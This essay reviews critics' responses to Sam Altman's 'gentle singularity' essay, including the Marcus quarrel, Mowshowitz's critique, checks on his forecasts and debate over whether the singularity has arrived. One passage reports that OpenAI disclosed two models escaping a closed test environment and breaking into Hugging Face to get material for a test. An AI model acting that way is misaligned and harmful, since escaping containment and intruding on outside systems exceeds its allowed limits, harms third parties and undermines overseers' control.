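James Pethokoukis, an economics commentator who favours fast technological progress, took a milder view. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, published in Faster, Please!, he called Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" but treated the essay as a serious attempt to inform as well as persuade. He thought Altman wanted to calm people down. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had been warning of 20% unemployment, and a Pew survey had found that only 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, against 56% of experts. But Pethokoukis doubted the timetable. Apart from heavy investment and what chief executives were saying, he wrote, he could find no sign of such rapid change in economic data, business adoption or financial markets.

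### The outage

Most critics challenged the essay's forecasts and ignored the sentence about ChatGPT's power. heise online responded to that sentence directly, writing that Altman made it sound as if the world would come to a standstill if such systems failed, but that "the world is still standing" after widespread ChatGPT outages only hours earlier.

The outage is irrelevant to ChatGPT's ability, since a surgeon on holiday is still a good surgeon. It does test how much people depend on ChatGPT, and Altman himself wrote that people "rely" on it. If hundreds of millions of people relied on it for important tasks, they should have suffered without it. Some presumably did, though heise online offers no evidence either way. Others could wait a few hours, or use a search engine or another chatbot. A power cut of the same length would have been much worse. OpenAI seemed to accept this difference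 in *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), where it expected advanced AI to become a utility on a par with electricity "in the coming years".

The outage argument is also too strict for a comparison with people, because the world carried on while emperors slept. Emperors had one advantage over ChatGPT, since their laws and officials kept working during that time.

### The quarrel with Gary Marcus

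Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of OpenAI's most persistent critics, responded to the essay within hours. Wilkins reports in *Sam Altman Goes Off at AI Skeptic* that Marcus wrote that Altman kept making "bigger and bigger promises that are harder to keep", and asked whether Elizabeth Holmes had done the same. Holmes ran Theranos, a blood-testing company valued at $9 billion before investigators found that its leaders had deceived investors about its technology.

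Altman replied that he couldn't tell whether Marcus was "a troll or just extremely intellectually dishonest". He pointed to "hundreds of millions of happy users", the fifth-biggest website in the world, and people who called ChatGPT the biggest change to their productivity ever. Marcus answered that he would be praising OpenAI if it weren't for the hype, which had "massively overstated what the technology can do today and in the near future".

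Altman and Marcus were arguing about different things. Altman defended ChatGPT's reach with the same evidence he gives in the essay, and Marcus did not dispute it. Marcus was complaining about its ability, which the number of users cannot settle, because things that don't work, such as horoscopes, can be popular too.

The comparison with Holmes is unfair in one important respect. Anyone could open ChatGPT and see how well it answered, while a Theranos patient had no easy way to check a blood test. But Marcus was writing about promises, and Altman's essay contains many.

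His complaint about what the technology could do "today" would be a good objection if "powerful" meant able, since o3 did badly on puzzles that ordinary people solve. An earlier post suggests that Altman did not mean that. In *Three Observations*, from February 2025, Altman (2025) wrote that "in a decade, perhaps" everyone on earth would be able to accomplish more than the most impactful person could at the time. If the June sentence was about accomplishment, Altman was claiming that a chatbot had already passed every human in history, only four months after he wrote that ordinary people with AI might take ten years to pass the most impactful person of 2025.

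Still, the exchange shows how the ambiguity helped Altman. Readers who take the sentence as a claim about ability will be very impressed, and a critic who objects on those grounds gets an answer about users. He may not have intended this, and he does mention the users in the next sentence of the essay. He could have avoided the ambiguity by writing "more widely used" or "more influential".

Marcus's case was weaker on the near future. He called GPT-5 "an immense disappointment" after its release in August 2025. In *Things are so desperate at OpenAI*, he accused Altman of scaling back "insane expectations" that Altman had built himself. Marcus also argued that deep learning, the method behind these models, had hit a wall on reasoning and factual accuracy, at least until someone invented a new technique. Fourteen months later OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, so the wall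 on reasoning did not last, whether new techniques, larger models or both got past it. His complaint about factual accuracy has held up better, since ChatGPT still got one in ten questions about voting wrong in October 2026.

### Too reassuring?

Other critics thought Altman had made the future sound too safe. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz went through Altman's essay almost line by line. He thanked Altman for publishing it but accused him of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be.

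He is unimpressed by Altman's reassurance that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. People did those things in 1000 BCE, he points out, so the prediction amounts to saying that people will be alive. He also rejects the argument that workers will adapt as they did after the industrial revolution. Earlier machines were tools that people used to do more, he argues, but superintelligence would also do the new jobs better than people could.

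Mowshowitz doubts Altman's prediction of a slow "merge" between people and machines because he expects many kinds of work to follow the same path as chess. At first humans beat computers, and then computers beat humans. For a while a human and a computer working together could still beat a computer alone, but eventually the human no longer added anything.

He is hardest on Altman's plan for safety, which he reduces to solving alignment, making superintelligence cheap and muddling through. He finds it contradictory because Altman wants AI systems to act on what people "collectively really want" but also wants to give individual users a lot of freedom. When those aims conflict, Altman leaves the decision to a conversation that society has yet to start.

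Zeff (2025), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will have ‘novel insights’ next year*, made both complaints, describing the essay as "hyping up the promise of AGI" while "downplaying its arrival". The two are compatible because a company can gain both by exaggerating what its product will do and by playing down dangers that might bring regulation. Mowshowitz suspects the second motive, and reads the essay's closing lines as "don't regulate me".

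Mowshowitz's critique quotes most of the essay but skips the paragraph about ChatGPT's power, though that paragraph warns about misalignment long before the "serious challenges" that he says Altman finally gets to near the end. The warning probably wouldn't have satisfied him, because it is about small faults that a company can find and repair in a product with many users, while he is worried about AI that people can no longer compete with.

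### How the forecasts turned out

Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, said Altman and Amodei were making "very bold, very testable predictions", and everybody would soon know whether they were right. A year and a half later, some of Altman's predictions can be checked.

Altman wrote that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can "figure out novel insights", and it did. Besides OpenAI's results in mathematics, an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The proof has thrown the mathematical world into disarray, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

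In November 2025, OpenAI predicted that AI would make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. That forecast was too cautious by about two years. Altman may still have exaggerated elsewhere, but if OpenAI were hyping its technology, we would expect the forecast to have been too optimistic.

His statement that AI had already made scientists "two or three times more productive" is harder to check. Altman claimed only to have heard this from scientists, which may be true, since the most enthusiastic users are probably the most likely to tell him. But readers will naturally take it to describe scientists in general, and he cites no study to support that.

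The economist Robin Hanson doubted at the time that AI had made scientists two or three times more productive. If it had, he asked, wouldn't their wages be two or three times higher? His objection is weaker than it sounds. Mowshowitz put the question to o3-pro, a version of the model Altman praises in the essay, and got the answer that pay depends on bargaining and contracts and can lag behind a change in technology by years.

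Altman's most precise figure was 0.34 watt-hours for the energy use of an average ChatGPT query. heise online complained that he didn't explain the calculation, but the figure was close to the 0.3 watt-hours that the research group Epoch AI had independently estimated.

Altman's forecast for 2027 is still unresolved. He wrote that the year "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. Mowshowitz observed that a lot depends on "may" and on which tasks count. Robot vacuum cleaners, for example, already do one. According to heise online, people were still controlling Elon Musk's humanoid robots when Altman made the forecast.

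Even if all of Altman's forecasts came true, that would not make his claim about ChatGPT true, because he wrote "already". The proofs of 2026 came from models that did not exist in June 2025. Later evidence could support the claim only if it concerned the ChatGPT of June 2025, for example if researchers found that o3 had abilities nobody had known how to draw out. Likewise, any argument from ChatGPT's reach has to rely on the audience it had at the time.

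The results of 2026 weaken the broader accusation that Altman was promising more than the technology could deliver. They make it more likely that he had good grounds for his optimism, although they don't rule out a lucky guess.

### From the event horizon to the eve

Altman's language about the singularity is harder to defend than his forecasts. He said in June 2025 that humanity was past the event horizon, in July 2026 that it was in the singularity, and in December 2026 that it was only on the eve of the singularity. The first two statements are compatible, because the event horizon comes before the singularity, but the third contradicts the second. AI became much more capable between July and December, so a loss of capability cannot explain the change in wording.

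"I've been waiting for this my whole life," Altman said in the July interview, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). The interview appeared days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment. The models had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to get material that would help them complete the test.

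Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney replied that Altman was wrong about the singularity. *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) uses the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge's 1993 definition, which requires that machine intelligence exceed human intelligence and begin to improve itself so fast that people can no longer predict or control the result.

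They say today's systems do neither. A language model's internal settings are fixed once a company has trained it, and the model that broke into Hugging Face was unchanged afterwards. Making it smarter takes another training run, which people start and supply with data. They add that "surpass" assumes intelligence can be measured on a single scale. AI outperforms nearly everyone at drafting a contract but fails at things any child can do, so there is no overall answer to whether AI or humans are more intelligent.

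The point about fixed settings proves less than they suggest, because a model that designed and trained a better successor without human help would satisfy Vinge's definition even if its own settings never changed. Their better point is that people still start and direct the process, which Altman had conceded in the essay when he called AI-assisted research only a "larval" form of self-improvement. The argument about the ladder also applies to the sentence about ChatGPT. If "powerful" means able in general, there may be no fact about whether ChatGPT or Isaac Newton is more powerful, only about which is better at each task.

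Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The models at Hugging Face were working on a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Quiroz-Gutierrez identifies a deeper problem with Altman's gradual version of the singularity. If it can begin while people remain in control and daily life seems normal, any new capability can be taken as another sign that it has arrived, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

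In December Altman sounded more worried. He told the a16z podcast that he was "a natural-born tech accelerationist" but cared much more about people staying in control of the future, Sanders reports. His confidence that full self-improvement would go well for people was "not super-high". He wanted AI labs to agree on common limits to how fast AI can improve itself (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). In the same interview he predicted the end of the common cold and suggested that future models might design nanobots and space elevators.

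A call for limits can still be hype, because it implies that the product is powerful enough to need them. Altman has long mixed promise with alarm. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026), a study of how ChatGPT became so hyped, quotes him in February 2023 calling the transition to superintelligence perhaps the most important, "and hopeful, and scary", project in human history.

Landymore found it comical that the head of one of the world's biggest AI companies had this new worry, and wrote, "If only there was someone who could do something about it." The joke is a little unfair, since a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful rival. But on the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. A delay costs a company money and sets back its work,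 so it is better evidence of sincerity than a proposal. Altman's warning would be more convincing if OpenAI postponed a model because of it.
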